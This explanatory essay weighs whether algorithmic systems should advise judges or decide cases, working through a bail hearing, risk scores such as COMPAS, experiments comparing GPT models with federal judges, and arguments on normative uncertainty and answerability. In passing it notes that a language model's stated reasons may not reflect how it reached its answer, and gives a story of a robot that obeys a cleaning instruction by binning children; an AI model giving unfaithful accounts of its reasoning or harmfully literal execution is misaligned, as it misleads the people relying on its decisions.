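# Should algorithmic justice systems advise human judges or decide for them? Moral judgement, relativity and agency

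## What it means for a system to advise a court or to decide a case

A formal justice system is a set of explicit rules, or a trained model, that turns the facts of a case into a verdict, a sentence, a score or a recommendation. Criminal courts already use simple ones. *Machine Decisions and Human Consequences* (Scantamburlo, Charlesworth and Cristianini, 2018) describes software in US and UK courts and correctional agencies that estimates the risk a person poses, to inform decisions on custody, bail, sentencing and parole. Some people think a good enough system should decide cases itself. Others would keep every decision with a human being, or would have the system advise a human judge who makes the binding decision. They disagree partly about accuracy and cost, and partly about whether a machine can make the moral judgements that are part of a judge's work, and what happens to the people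 who used to make them.

### One bail hearing under four arrangements

Suppose a 24-year-old man faces a charge of burgling a shop. The police arrested him last night, no court has convicted him, and someone must decide whether he goes home until his trial or waits in jail. He missed a court date two years ago. He works night shifts in a warehouse and lives with his sister, who has come to court to speak for him. The prosecutor asks for detention. The court could handle this in at least four ways:

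1. The judge decides alone. She reads the file, hears both lawyers and the sister, makes an order and gives her reasons.
2. The judge decides with a risk score, a statistical estimate of how likely a defendant is to reoffend or miss a court date. A clerk enters the man's record into a program, which returns a figure of 30%. The judge reads it, holds the same hearing and makes the order.
3. The program produces the order. It appears on the judge's screen at noon and takes effect at five o'clock unless she stops it.
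4. The program produces the order and it takes effect at once. No judge looks at this man's case, though people wrote the rules or chose the data, and a court may hear an appeal.

In the second arrangement, decision support, the system gives information or a recommendation and a human makes the binding decision. This is the usual example of a human in the loop, meaning that a human must act or approve before the system's output takes effect. In the third arrangement the human is on the loop, because the output takes effect unless she intervenes. Suppose the judge falls ill before acting on a case. With a human in the loop, there is no order until another judge hears the case, but with a human on the loop, the defendant goes home or to jail on the program's order. The fourth arrangement is an automated decision, which is binding and involves no human judgement on the individual case.

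A newer phrase, AI in the loop, describes a process that a human runs and to which an AI system contributes at set points. The judge might draft her order first, and a program might then compare the draft with the bail statute and flag that she has not dealt with the sister's offer of an address. The judge signs the order here, as in the second arrangement, but she also frames the question and forms her own view before the program contributes.

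These labels all describe formal powers, so a judge who approves every recommendation unread still counts as being in the loop. Whether real judges do this is an empirical question. Faulkner (2025), in *From Case Law to Code*, treats critical review as part of the purpose of having a human in the loop, which requires more of the judge than a signature. A court could also drift some way from the second arrangement towards the fourth without anyone deciding that it should. Berry (2023), in *The Limits of Computation*, observes that many computer systems began as aids to people's judgement and became indispensable, even as their workings outgrew their users' understanding.

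### Rules, scores and language models

The program at the hearing could be any of three kinds of system. The oldest is a set of hand-written legal rules. A lawyer and a programmer turn the bail statute into conditions such as "if the charge is on a certain list and the defendant has missed a court date within three years, then detain." The program takes facts entered in fixed fields and returns a result, and anyone with access to the rules can trace how it got there. Structured sentencing guidelines work similarly on paper. According to Faulkner's overview, they date from the 1970s and 1980s and were meant to reduce disparities between sentences.

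The fullest picture of a rule-based judge is a law professor's thought experiment, D'Amato's (1977) *Can/Should Computers Replace Judges?* In it, a computer holds all the constitutions, statutes and judicial decisions of a jurisdiction. An operator types in the facts of a dispute, and the computer may prompt for more before it prints a number such as 0.476 or -0.77. The plaintiff wins if the number is positive, and the defendant wins if it is negative. The size of the number shows how strongly existing law supports the winner, so a result near zero marks a close case. Because the same facts always give the same number, lawyers could type in the facts they hope to prove, then the facts the other side might prove, and see before trial whether the difference matters.

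Statistical risk scores are based on data about past defendants. In machine learning, the items in a person's record are called features, and what happened afterwards (whether they returned to court) is called the label. Scantamburlo and colleagues explain that designers usually choose the features and labels but do not write the function that connects them. A learning algorithm fits that function to a large set of labelled examples, and the function then calculates a score from a new person's features. Its past error rates are a guide to its future ones only if the new cases resemble the test cases, so a tool that did well in one county may do worse in another.

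The best-known example is COMPAS, short for Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions. The US firm Northpointe, now equivant, created it in 1998. Its original purpose was planning rehabilitation within the correctional system, but its use spread to sentencing, which the Wisconsin Supreme Court permitted, with warnings, in its Loomis judgment of 2016. COMPAS has separate scales for misconduct before trial, for reoffending in general and for violent reoffending. The pretrial scale draws on current and pending charges, earlier arrests, earlier failures while on release, housing, employment, community ties and substance abuse. The violence scale is a weighted sum:

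*violence score = −(w₁ × age) − (w₂ × age at first arrest) + (w₃ × history of violence) + (w₄ × vocational and educational problems) + (w₅ × history of non-compliance)*

Northpointe set each weight (w) by how strongly the item correlated with later violent offences in its own study data. Age counts negatively, so an older man who was first arrested late in life gets a lower score than a younger man with otherwise the same history. The score does not take into account what the defendant did this time or what he deserves for it. The firm treats the algorithm as a trade secret, so a defendant cannot check the calculation.

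Language models are the newest kind. They take in text, such as the police report, the lawyers' filings and the statute, and generate text word by word from patterns in their training text. The output can be a summary, a recommendation or a complete draft judgment with reasons. Before such models could do this job, Volokh (2019) argued in *Chief Justice Robots* that if a program could regularly beat human lawyers in brief-writing competitions, the same technology could produce AI judges that we should accept as no less reliable than human ones. He also thought that such a judge would need to write opinions explaining its decisions, because bare results would not be credible.

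A written opinion gives a defendant stated reasons to contest, which a score of 30% does not. But the reasons a language model gives may not match the process that produced its answer. Most of these models also choose their words partly at random, so the same facts can produce different drafts. D'Amato ruled this out by stipulating that his computer had to make the same decision every time.

### The parts of a decision

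The decision at a bail hearing has at least five parts, and a court could give a machine some of them and keep the others.

| Part | The question at the bail hearing | Where values come in |
|---|---|---|
| Finding facts | Did the notice of the earlier court date ever reach him? | How much proof to demand |
| Predicting | How likely is he to miss the next date or to reoffend? | What to predict |
| Interpreting the law | Is one missed date a "serious risk" of flight? | Open words such as "serious" |
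| Weighing values | How much risk justifies jailing an unconvicted man? | Throughout |
| Pronouncing the result | Who makes the order and gives reasons for it? | Who answers for it |

Weighing values is entirely a matter of moral judgement, but finding facts mostly isn't. D'Amato left fact-finding to people, usually a jury, because he thought no computer then in prospect could tell whether a claim about the world was true. He recognised that some questions involve both tasks. Whether a driver behaved "negligently", for example, depends partly on what happened and partly on what the law expects of drivers. He held that a legal system can choose to assign such questions to either the computer or the fact-finder. That seems right as a matter of engineering, but it means that the amount of moral judgement a machine does depends on what people enter into it. If the jury enters "the defendant drove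 negligently", it has already done most of the evaluating.

Interpretation is harder to classify as advising or deciding. The legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart held that valid legal rules bind judges but leave them fairly wide discretion. Later theorists, including Ronald Dworkin, looked for further principles in existing law that would settle the cases Hart had left open. If Hart is right, a machine that interprets the law must sometimes make choices that the law doesn't settle. Prediction can also be mistaken for interpretation. Faulkner mentions a 2016 model that predicted rulings of the European Court of Human Rights with about 79% accuracy. A forecast of what judges will say is useful to a lawyer preparing a case, but it isn't a view about what the law requires, since it would be just as accurate if the judges were wrong.

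Prediction is in one sense the safest part of a decision to hand over to a system, because events can prove a forecast wrong. But someone still has to choose what to forecast. New arrests are easy to count, but they partly reflect where the police patrol. Missed court dates include people who fled the state as well as people whose bus broke down.

Then there is the threshold. As Scantamburlo and colleagues describe, many classifiers work in two steps: the program computes a score and then compares it with a cut-off. Moving the cut-off trades one kind of error for another. At a bail hearing a false positive is a man in jail who would have come back, and a false negative is a man at home who absconds or commits an offence. Suppose that *p* is the probability that the defendant fails if released, *R* is how bad it is to release someone who then fails, and *D* is how bad it is to jail someone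 who would have returned. The expected harm of release is *p* × *R* and that of detention is (1 − *p*) × *D*. Detention has the lower expected harm when

*p* > *D* / (*D* + *R*).

If the two errors are equally bad, the threshold is 50% and the man with a score of 30% goes home. If a court thinks that a failure on release is four times as bad as a needless detention, the threshold falls to 20% and he goes to jail with the same score. Detaining a hundred men with his score would prevent about 30 failures and jail about 70 men who would have caused no trouble. Whether that trade is acceptable depends on *D* and *R*, which are moral weights that no amount of data can settle.

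The formula is crude because it groups a missed bus with a violent attack and assumes that harms to different people can offset each other. Someone who believes it is wrong to jail an unconvicted person for what he might do would reject the whole calculation, but that is also a moral position about the threshold.

The four arrangements differ in who takes this position and when. A judge who is given only a percentage can set her own threshold and adjust it for each defendant. When the program issues the order, someone has fixed the threshold in advance for every defendant. A program that prints "high risk" instead of a number falls in between, because its designers have already partly set the threshold for her.

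### Moral agency, legal authority and causing an outcome

Moral agency is the capacity to judge what is right, to act on that judgement and to answer for it. Answering for a decision includes accepting a penalty, listening to the complaint of the person affected, explaining the decision to them, and being able to see if it was wrong.

Legal authority is the power to make an order that binds people. A woman watching her brother's hearing has moral agency and may be right that jailing him is unjust, but she has no authority over the result. A judge bound by a statute that makes detention compulsory has the authority to sign the order but almost no room to apply her own view of it. She is still a moral agent, and she can say in open court that the law is unjust, or resign. A legislature could give a program's orders binding force by statute. That would settle the program's legal status, but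 not whether anything in the arrangement can judge or answer for what it does.

Causing an outcome takes even less. If a sorting machine had misdirected the notice of the man's earlier hearing, it would have helped put the missed date on his record, but nobody would blame it. A risk score can also contribute to an outcome by tipping a judge towards detention. The COMPAS violence scale is a sum of five terms, so it is hard to see how it could be a moral agent, however much its output matters. A language model that writes reasons and apologies is a less obvious case, though writing an apology requires less than being able to answer for a decision.

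### McCarthy, Weizenbaum and D'Amato

The argument over machine judges is about fifty years old. John McCarthy, a founder of artificial intelligence research, asked what judges know that we could not tell a computer. His question implies that if a judge's knowledge is information, someone can in principle write it down and give it to a machine.

Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), had personal reasons to resist handing judgement to computers. In the 1960s he wrote a program, known as ELIZA or DOCTOR, that imitated a psychotherapist by turning the user's statements back into questions. His secretary, who had watched him build it, asked him to leave the room while she typed to it, and some psychiatrists proposed automating therapy. *Judging Computation* (Berry, 2024) quotes the central passage on judging from his book *Computer Power and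 Human Reason* (1976). Weizenbaum grants that computers can make judicial decisions and that some may even be correct, but "always and necessarily on bases no human being should be willing to accept". He argues that the limits that matter are ethical, and that since nobody yet knows how to make computers wise, "we ought not now to give computers tasks that demand wisdom".

These statements differ on whether the ban on machine judges is permanent. "Always and necessarily" means that it is, while "now" suggests that it would lapse if someone found a way to make a computer wise. *A Response to John McCarthy* (Weizenbaum, 1976), his reply to McCarthy's hostile review of the book, supports the permanent reading. Weizenbaum says that he sees no bound on the intelligence a computer could in principle attain, but that a computer would learn from a different experience of the world, so its intelligence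 would stay alien to human intelligence in some areas of human affairs.

McCarthy (1976), in *Reply to Weizenbaum's Reply and Challenge to a Debate*, offered people who are both deaf and blind as a counterexample to the idea that understanding needs a full set of human senses. They experience the world very differently and still arrive at views of it surprisingly like everyone else's. This is a good point, but it does less against Weizenbaum's broader claim, because a deaf and blind person still grows up among people, has a body and can fear prison. McCarthy also argued that when a program gives bad answers, the fault lies in wrong assumptions in the data or the program itself, not in logic. The threshold in the bail case fits that description well. If the program jails too many people, someone chose the wrong weights, and McCarthy would have us correct them. Weizenbaum could accept all of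 this and still ask who had the standing to choose the weights.

When the two men's written exchange turned to tasks that computers should not do, they argued about psychotherapy, not judging. D'Amato returned to courts a year later and asked what we would lose if we lost a judge's human judgement. Suppose that a judge unconsciously favours litigants who behave deferentially. Nobody would want to preserve that bias, and a programmer can simply leave deference out. To isolate the question, D'Amato made two bold assumptions: that legal theorists had made the law completely determinate, even in the hardest cases, and that installing the computer would reduce human discretion to zero. The first assumption strongly favours the computer, because if existing law already fixes every answer, the weighing of values is over before the computer starts, and whatever a human judge could add may well be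 mostly bias.

D'Amato's objection to Weizenbaum doesn't depend on that assumption. He pointed out that most people could not afford a psychotherapist, so their alternative to a computer was no therapy at all, and anyone who wanted to ban the machine had to show that it did considerable harm. He suggested that similar considerations apply to courts. The parallel is imperfect because a defendant, unlike a patient using a therapy program, cannot choose to leave. But courts are slow and expensive too, and a man who waits three weeks in jail for a careful human hearing is harmed by the wait.

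## The case for letting the system decide

People who would let the system decide count that three-week wait as an injustice in itself. Even if the careful hearing ends with the man's release, he has already lost three weeks, and perhaps his warehouse job, because no judge had a free hour. Bridget McCormack, a former chief justice of the Michigan Supreme Court, now heads the American Arbitration Association, which has developed an AI system to decide disputes in arbitration. In arbitration, the parties agree to accept a private decision-maker's ruling. Feiner, in *All rise for JudgeGPT*, points out that such a system would make mistakes, as judges do, but would never have more cases than it had time to decide. According to *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, the University of Chicago Law School's report of an April 2026 lecture by the law professor Eric Posner, such systems promise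 faster and much cheaper decisions. More judges would also shorten the wait, but someone has to pay for them, and the man is in jail in the meantime.

Supporters of automation only have to show that a program would be fairer than existing courts, not that it would be fair. A judge at a bail hearing already uses the defendant's arrest record to predict whether he will come back, so uneven policing distorts her forecast as well as the program's. If a minority makes up 40% of the people who come before the bail court and 50% of the people it jails, the court has added a disparity that wasn't there when the cases arrived. A researcher can check whether the program would add more or less at the same stage. Even a judge or program that adds no disparity still passes on the effects of earlier policing.

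### The Better Decision Argument

Cox (2026), in *Hardwiring Hercules?*, calls the general form of this reasoning the Better Decision Argument and finds it mainly in the work of two law professors, Aziz Huq and Cary Coglianese. One objection to machine decisions is that a program with biased data will treat the man at the bail hearing unfairly. Human judges are often biased too, so this objection supports a right to whichever decision is less biased. Another objection is that processing him as a number offends his dignity. But an overworked official can do that too, and a prompt decision might show him more respect than a slow and cursory one. On this view, the objectors name features of a good decision and assume that only people can supply them, when whether a machine can do so is a technical question whose answer may change as machines improve.

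The argument is weaker in cases where a program made a serious error. Tammy Dobbs lost half of her medical assistance because an algorithm ignored one of her health conditions, and a lawsuit revealed the error. Cox reports Huq's reply that human review brings a short-term gain, but correcting the machine may be better in the long run. A review helps one person, while a corrected program helps everyone with the same condition. This is a good answer once someone has found the error, but it is less reassuring before then, because reviewing individual cases is one way people find such errors.

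Huq also argues that machine decisions involve human judgement, which people exercise earlier, when they choose the data, the label and the threshold. People who demand a human decision are therefore demanding human judgement at a particular moment, after the program has classified the person. Defenders of automation can argue that a committee that has months to think and critics to read its drafts will set a bail threshold better than a judge with forty cases on her list.

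Huq makes an exception for decisions that involve ethically charged judgements, and in 2020 he thought automated judging fanciful. Someone who wants a program to decide bail therefore has to go further than he does. Cox doubts that the exception will last, because it rested partly on machines' inability to imitate moral reasoning, and language models now write passable discussions of ethics and superficially plausible judicial opinions. As machines improve, a supporter of the exception would need some reason why they should not make moral judgements even if they made them well.

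### Consistency and the rule of law

Suppose the man with the 30% score comes before a judge who detains anyone above 25%. A co-worker with the same record and charge comes before another judge, who detains only above 40%. One man goes to jail and the other goes home, and nothing about the two men explains the difference. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argues that algorithms can eliminate this "unwanted variability in judgments", which he calls noise. A program with one threshold treats the two men alike. It may treat both badly, and Sunstein claims "no noise" in his title but only "potentially" less bias. Some variation is desirable, since disagreement among judges is one way the law changes, but few people would defend a difference that depends on which courtroom was free.

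The philosopher Duncan MacIntosh goes further, arguing in *Autonomous Weapons and the Nature of Law and Morality* (MacIntosh, 2016) that the values behind the rule of law require us to automate law as far as possible, including making and enforcing it. In his view, the point of the rule of law is that people live by principles applied impartially for everyone's benefit. Human officials are partial, get tired, give in to impulse and can't work out everything their principles imply. A machine need not have these failings. Fallible people would design it, but they could take their time, with colleagues checking the work and interest groups commenting on it.

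He also thinks people set the standard for machines too high. A justice system divides its labour, so nobody has to be wise about everything. An expert at gathering evidence doesn't have to be an expert at selecting a jury. A machine that took over one role would only have to perform as well as the fallible person it replaced. In his view, much of the system already works this way, because police officers enforce laws they have no power to change.

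MacIntosh recognises that this picture may assume a mistaken conception of law. He distinguishes a rote conception, on which law is the literal application of unambiguous rules, from a deliberation conception, on which it is a continuing argument about what the rules should be, what they mean and whether they fit the case. Law looks easy to automate on the rote conception, but on the deliberation conception only some parts do, such as parking enforcement. Even under rote law, he says, people must sometimes decide whether to comply with a rule at all, and a machine that did the same would have to deliberate and justify itself as a person does. In the bail hearing, whether the man missed a court date within three years is close to a rote question, but whether one missed date makes him a "serious risk" is open to argument. So the appeal to the rule of law is most persuasive where the law is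 already clear, as D'Amato more or less assumed all law to be.

### Two experiments with language models and federal judges

Until recently nobody could test how a machine would handle the arguable parts. Posner and Saran did so in *Judge AI* (2025) by giving OpenAI's GPT-4o an experiment that 31 US federal judges had already taken. Holger Spamann and Lars Klöhn had published the judges' results in 2016. The materials simulated an appeal in a war crimes case taken from a real prosecution at the international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia (CLS Blue Sky Blog, *The Role of AI in Judicial Decision-Making*, 2025). The researchers created four versions of the case by varying whether the defendant came across as sympathetic or unsympathetic and whether the lower court's decision agreed with precedent or departed from it. A decision-maker who strictly followed the law would respond to the precedent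 and ignore the defendant's character.

Precedent strongly affected GPT-4o's decisions and sympathy didn't, and law students who took the same test had behaved similarly. The judges showed the opposite pattern and were influenced by sympathy. Posner and Saran then reworded the model's instructions to make it decide more like a judge, but this didn't work. Only 31 judges were spread over the four versions, about eight for each. That is enough to suggest that judges don't apply precedent mechanically, but too few to measure precisely how much sympathy influences them.

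Their second paper, *Silicon Formalism*, compared GPT-5 with 61 federal judges on a more ordinary dispute. A driver gives a friend a lift, they have an accident, and the injured passenger sues. The court must first decide which state's law applies. Lawtee Blog's *Has the AI Inflection Point Arrived for the Legal Industry?* lists the three things that varied: whether the governing law was a rule or a standard, how sympathetic the parties were, and where the accident happened. A rule might always apply the law of the place of the accident, while a standard might require the law of the state with the closest connection to the dispute, which leaves more to judgement. GPT-5 reached the legally correct result in 100% of cases and the judges in 52%, which is about what chance would produce in a choice between two states' laws. The judges followed the law somewhat more often under the rule than under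 the standard, but the difference was not statistically significant.

OpenAI has since replaced both models, so doubts about their competence may be out of date. The pattern also appears in other companies' models. In experiments covering about 50,000 decisions, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash largely ignored justice when told to follow the law, and disregarded legal rules when told to do justice. Human participants balanced law and justice.

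Posner and Saran think the judges' apparent weakness may be a strength, so they don't conclude from the 100% that the programs should take over. A judge can depart from a rule when following it would produce a bad result, and the score counts every such departure as an error. University of Chicago Law School's *AI Research From Eric Posner, Shivam Saran Featured in Washington Post* reproduces a commentary saying that the results show either the fallibility of human judges or their superior wisdom. Posner and Saran lean towards wisdom mainly because GPT-4o decided as law students did, and hardly anyone thinks that students are better judges than experienced professionals.

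This argument is weaker than it looks, because judges can be better than students at many things, such as running a trial, without being better at ignoring a defendant's charm. A defender of automation could say that precedent should keep out exactly this kind of sympathy for an appealing war criminal. The choice-of-law result is even harder to attribute to wisdom, because the University of Chicago Law School reports that the judges sometimes made plain factual or legal errors. The gap between 52% and 100% probably reflects both good judgement and carelessness, and we can't tell from the scores how much is due to each. Neither experiment tested the whole of a judge's job, because the participants received the facts on paper and had no witnesses to assess.

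Posner gave three further reasons in his lecture. A language model's stated reasons may not be what produced its decision. Courts also operate within hierarchies and under political pressures that would be hard to reproduce artificially. The models learn from published opinions, which give the "official story" of how judges decide and omit much of what influences their decisions. He expects judges to keep their jobs and rely increasingly on AI tools, often without saying so.

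### The bail simulation and the missing outcomes

The best-known evidence that a program could beat judges at bail decisions predates these models. In a 2017 working paper, *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, the computer scientist Jon Kleinberg and his colleagues trained a machine-learning model on part of the data from New York City bail decisions made between 2008 and 2013, then simulated which defendants it would have detained. The model predicted failures on release more accurately than the judges had. In the simulation, a court that followed it could have cut those failures by about a quarter while jailing the same number of people, or jailed about 40% fewer people with no more failures. The model still did better than the judges when the researchers required the racial make-up of the people it jailed to match that of the people arrested. These results are a reconstruction of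 past cases, so they don't show how judges would behave if they received such advice.

The simulation also had to deal with what researchers call the selective labels problem. The records show whether a released defendant came back to court, but not whether a jailed defendant would have. If the model would have released someone the judge jailed, the researchers have no outcome with which to score that choice. They could use the outcomes of released defendants with similar records, but the judge may have seen something that the records omit. For example, a defendant with a clean record may have told her that he had no intention of coming back. The defendants she jailed would then be riskier than those she released, even though they look identical in the data, and the model would seem better than it is.

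Kleinberg and his colleagues partly got round this by using differences in leniency between judges. Suppose two judges each see 100 similar defendants, assigned more or less at random. The lenient one releases 90, of whom 9 fail. The strict one releases 80, of whom 7 fail. The program starts with the lenient judge's 90 and jails the 10 it rates riskiest. If 4 of those 10 were among the failures, the program has released 80 people, of whom 5 fail. It has jailed as many people as the strict judge, with two fewer failures, and the comparison uses only observed outcomes. The method depends on the two judges' caseloads being alike. It also can't test a program that would release people whom even the most lenient judge detained.

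Even a perfect solution to this problem would not settle what the score measures. The simulation counts a bail decision as good if it avoids failures without jailing more people than necessary. A judge who released a man because he was his mother's only carer would look like a poor forecaster, though she may not have been trying to forecast. Kleinberg's team knew that judges may have other aims and tested some alternatives, but we still have to choose an aim before we can say that the program did better.

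### When nobody is sure what a better decision is

Cox bases her objection to the Better Decision Argument on this point. She argues that a right to a better decision is of little use if nobody is sure what would make it better. She calls this normative uncertainty, meaning uncertainty about what one ought to do that remains when all the facts are known. The bail threshold is an example, since even a perfect forecast would not determine where to set it.

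Two other problems are easy to confuse with this one. The first is value alignment, the technical problem of getting a machine to do what its makers intend. Cox gives an example from a children's programme, in which children tell a robot to make sure they never have to clean their playroom again, and it puts them in the rubbish. The children knew what they wanted but gave a bad instruction. The second is disagreement, which needs at least two people, whereas a judge sitting alone can be uncertain, and so can a programmer with complete control over the machine.

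Designers usually build a machine by picking the most plausible objective and programming that. Cox thinks this is irrational when the choice is uncertain, and she gives two arguments. She imagines a judge who divides her confidence between complete theories of what a judge ought to do. The judge's credence in a theory is how likely she thinks it is to be right, from 0 to 1.

Suppose first that our bail judge has a credence of 0.51 that the law allows her either to detain or to release this man, and 0.49 that it forbids her to detain him. A program that follows the likelier theory might detain him, since that theory allows it. But both theories allow release, so releasing him is no worse under the first theory and avoids a 49% chance of detaining him wrongly. Decision theorists say that release dominates detention here, and a program that has discarded the second theory can't take that into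 account.

The other argument is about stakes. Suppose the judge is 90% confident in a protective theory, which holds that a 30% risk justifies detention and that releasing the man would be a minor mistake. She gives the other 10% to a liberty theory, which holds that jailing an unconvicted man because of a forecast is a grave wrong. Suppose also that the minor mistake has a badness of 1 and the grave wrong a badness of 20.

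| Order | If the protective theory is right (0.9) | If the liberty theory is right (0.1) | Expected wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detain | 0 | 20 | 0.1 × 20 = 2.0 |
| Release | 1 | 0 | 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 |

On these numbers, she should release him even though she is 90% confident that detention is the right order. Detention is the better choice only if her credence in the liberty theory is below 1 in 21, or just under 5%. Suppose a second defendant has a score of 70% and a history of violence, so that releasing him would be a serious wrong on the protective theory, say 10. The expected wrong of releasing him is 0.9 × 10 = 9, against 2 for detaining him, so she should detain him. A program that follows only the protective theory detains both men, and one that follows only the liberty theory releases both.

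This gives a new defence to people who say that a court should treat each defendant as an individual. The usual reply is that a program can take account of any number of details. Cox answers that a detail may matter only under a theory that the programmers considered and rejected. A new fact can also change how plausible the theories seem. A judge who learns that the man is his mother's only carer may start to doubt a theory that treats this as irrelevant.

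A program could do the table's arithmetic for every defendant, but the 1 and the 20 come from different moral theories, and nothing guarantees that the theories share a scale, or that each of them has one. Cox says that nobody has solved this problem. That counts against human judges too, who have no better method and may never have thought about their credences. Her argument defeats the claim that a well-calibrated machine settles the matter, but it doesn't show that judges handle normative uncertainty better than a program would. The experiments with federal judges didn't test that.

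Cox would ask how much to decide at once, which she calls the scope of choice, rather than whether people or machines decide better. Installing a conventional program settles a large class of cases in advance, which can be sensible. Drivers do well to decide beforehand that they won't swerve for squirrels, because there's no time to think on the road, and the rule may be worth having even if it fails for kangaroos. Courts are different, she suggests, because facing hard cases is part of their purpose, and it is often rational to leave a hard choice open until the details are in. She doesn't say how narrow the scope should be, and deciding in advance may suit minor traffic fines better than bail. She also notes that some computer scientists now design systems that treat their own objective as uncertain, act cautiously and ask a person when in doubt. Such a system might suit a court better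 than a conventional program, but it would no longer be deciding alone.

### The reasons that human judges leave out

Cox is equally critical of the case for human judges. She argues that conscientious judges often don't give aligned explanations, in which the reasons that justify a decision are also the reasons that produced it, even when their motives are good and they know exactly what those motives are. Many people think human judges have a decisive advantage because they can explain themselves, and she says these people want aligned explanations.

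In her example, a security researcher named Turner sees a driverless car heading for a crowded junction. She hacks into it and makes it swerve, and it hits a cyclist, Primo, who sues her. On one theory, Primo should win because the law must not let people use his body as a mere means of saving others. On the other, Turner should win because public necessity is a complete defence. The judge finds the theories equally credible, and on each of them the wrong ruling would be an obvious and serious mistake, so he may rationally toss a coin. But he can't rationally say so in his opinion, because on both theories the case has a clear right answer and a ruling based on a coin toss would be wrong. He writes an opinion about public necessity and doesn't mention the coin.

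A judge rarely finds two theories so evenly balanced, but Cox thinks the same thing happens with unequal credences. The bail judge in the table would write the best opinion she could in favour of releasing the man, and would be unlikely to admit in it that she was 90% sure she ought to detain him. If Cox is right, defendants who demand an aligned explanation from a program are asking for something they often don't get from a judge.

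The judge, however, knows about the coin and could disclose it, whereas a language model's account of its reasons may bear no relation to how it produced the answer. This difference matters to someone investigating a suspicious pattern of rulings, but it does little for a defendant who has only the opinion to read. Posner ended up favouring the human judge, partly because of close calls: "I want a human to flip the coin so we can argue about it". On Cox's account, a rational judge would never mention the coin, so people could argue only about the reasons in the opinion, and they could do the same with a program's opinion.

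## The case for keeping the decision with a human

Many objections to machine judges are objections to bad decisions. They would no longer apply if a program's opinions were as well argued as a human judge's, and its orders as accurate and unbiased. Some philosophers think a person should still decide. Taylor (2023), in *Justice by Algorithm*, examines this view by comparing two imaginary judges. Judge Judy weighs each case and chooses the sentence herself. Judge Joe doesn't use his own judgement and always adopts the recommendation of ProTRACTOR, a program exactly as good at choosing sentences as Judy. Since the two judges' sentences are equally good, if Joe's courtroom lacks anything of value, the lack must be in how he reaches his sentences.

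Nobody could confirm today that a real program was as good as Judy. According to *Artificial Intelligence at Sentencing* (2025), we have no adequate criteria for comparing the two, because plausible ones would require a better theory of how much to punish people than anyone has developed. But assuming that a program is as good helps to separate the arguments for human judges from worries about quality.

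It also helps to test each argument on two easy cases. Few people mind if a machine issues a parking fine, so an argument that forbids this is probably too broad. The second case is the bail judge with forty cases on her list. If she can't meet the standard an argument sets either, that argument gives us little reason to prefer her to the program.

### The reasons that produced the decision

Many people think a man sent to jail is owed the reasons that actually produced the decision. The philosopher Tasioulas, in *The Rule of Algorithm and the Rule of Law*, defends this view without relying on mercy or democracy. He starts from a deliberately thin idea of the rule of law, which requires that laws be public, clear, stable and possible to obey, and that officials follow them. For the reasons MacIntosh gave, a machine looks strongest on the last requirement, which the legal theorist Lon Fuller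 called congruence.

Tasioulas argues that congruence matters because the rule of law respects people's rational autonomy, their capacity to weigh reasons and decide what to do. People can take the law into account in their plans only if officials will later judge them by the same law. He concludes that a decision must result from the law as well as match it.

A learned model's decision may have no explanation, or only one that an ordinary defendant can't follow. The explanation may also be clear but of the wrong kind. One image classifier told wolves from huskies by checking for snow in the picture, which can give the right answer without using any features of the animal. Lex Machina, a program that forecasts US patent cases, uses data such as the names of the judges and law firms. A court that decided cases this way might often reach the legally correct result, but the losing side could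 hardly accept its choice of law firm as a reason for losing. Finally, a program might attach a sound legal argument that had played no part in the result, which Tasioulas suggests would only seem valuable.

Volokh accepts that his AI judge would give only reasons that support its decision, not an account of how it got there. He can ask what a defendant loses if the opinion is correct and his lawyer can test every step of it on appeal. Part of Tasioulas's answer is that the defendant loses the assurance that the decision's agreement with the law was not a coincidence. This is less persuasive if the program is reliable, because a long record of correct decisions also provides assurance. That leaves the claim that a person deserves to have the law itself decide his case, which will not persuade someone who cares only about results.

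Ryberg (2022), in *Sentencing and Algorithmic Transparency*, argues that valuing judges' reasons doesn't necessarily commit us to a view about algorithmic transparency, because it depends on what the reasons are for. A good opinion may be enough to make an appeal possible even when nobody can trace the program's calculations, but it isn't enough to show that the law produced the result.

The argument also counts against only some machines. Tasioulas allows that a program with hand-written rules might meet the demand for reasons, since the rules that justify its result also generate it. A camera system that fines every car that overstays gives the driver the real reason for her fine. If a neural network fined her because her car resembled the cars of people who overstay, she would have the same complaint as the man in jail, with much less at stake. So the argument applies to fines as well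 as prison sentences, but it doesn't rule out automation in either case.

The judge with forty cases does badly here. She ticks "risk of flight" on a form, but she may have been swayed by the charge, the lack of time or the man's manner. Cox, as we saw, doubts that even careful judges give their real reasons. Tasioulas anticipates the complaint that he has compared machines with ideal judges. He replies that a human court could at least meet the ideal, so people can reasonably hope that it will. *Artificial Intelligence and Sentencing* supports him a little. It responds to the legal scholar Vincent Chiao, who had argued that we should compare computers with existing courts, that we can't recognise an improvement unless we know what ideal we are aiming at. That seems right, but an ideal that both the judge and the program miss doesn't favour either of them, and the hope of a better court is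 more use to a reformer than to the man at his hearing.

Courts also accept some decisions without reasons. Tamez and Symons, in *Artificial Intelligence and the Dignity of the Judiciary*, point out that jury deliberations are a protected black box. They think a jury differs from an opaque algorithm because we trust the procedure and can identify a person responsible for the decision. If they are right, a defendant may care less about seeing the reasons for a decision than about having someone who is accountable for it.

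### Someone to answer for the decision

Tasioulas argues separately that a judge can take responsibility for a ruling in a way that even a rule-based program with perfectly clear reasons cannot. A judge commits herself to following the law, to keeping her rulings in line with it, and to the ruling in the particular case. She can take responsibility for these commitments because she could have refused any of them. Tasioulas thinks that a losing party can value this even while believing the ruling was wrong, and that it partly explains why people with weak cases still want their day in court. Volokh sees a judge's oath and sense of responsibility only as means to good results, so he thinks nothing is missing if the results are just as good.

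The best reply to Tasioulas is that the people who designed the program can answer for it. He agrees, but says that answering for a program is a different kind of responsibility from answering for a decision about one person. Suppose a committee set the bail threshold at 25% and the man with the 30% score asks its members why he is in jail. They can defend the threshold, but none of them has formed a view of him. The judge can tell him what she thought of the missed court date and his sister's offer.

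A human judge has less of an advantage over an algorithm when she has less discretion. If a statute makes detention compulsory, she can still object to it in court, but she too will explain the detention by citing a decision that other people made about a whole class of defendants.

Even a rushed judge meets the demand for answerability better than the demand for reasons. She made the order, her name is on it, and a lawyer can challenge her about it that afternoon. For a parking fine, most drivers would be content with an office that answers for the whole scheme and corrects its mistakes. Tasioulas doesn't say how much weight to give answerability against speed or consistency. He expects the balance to vary by use, so he could accept automated fines without giving up his argument about prison.

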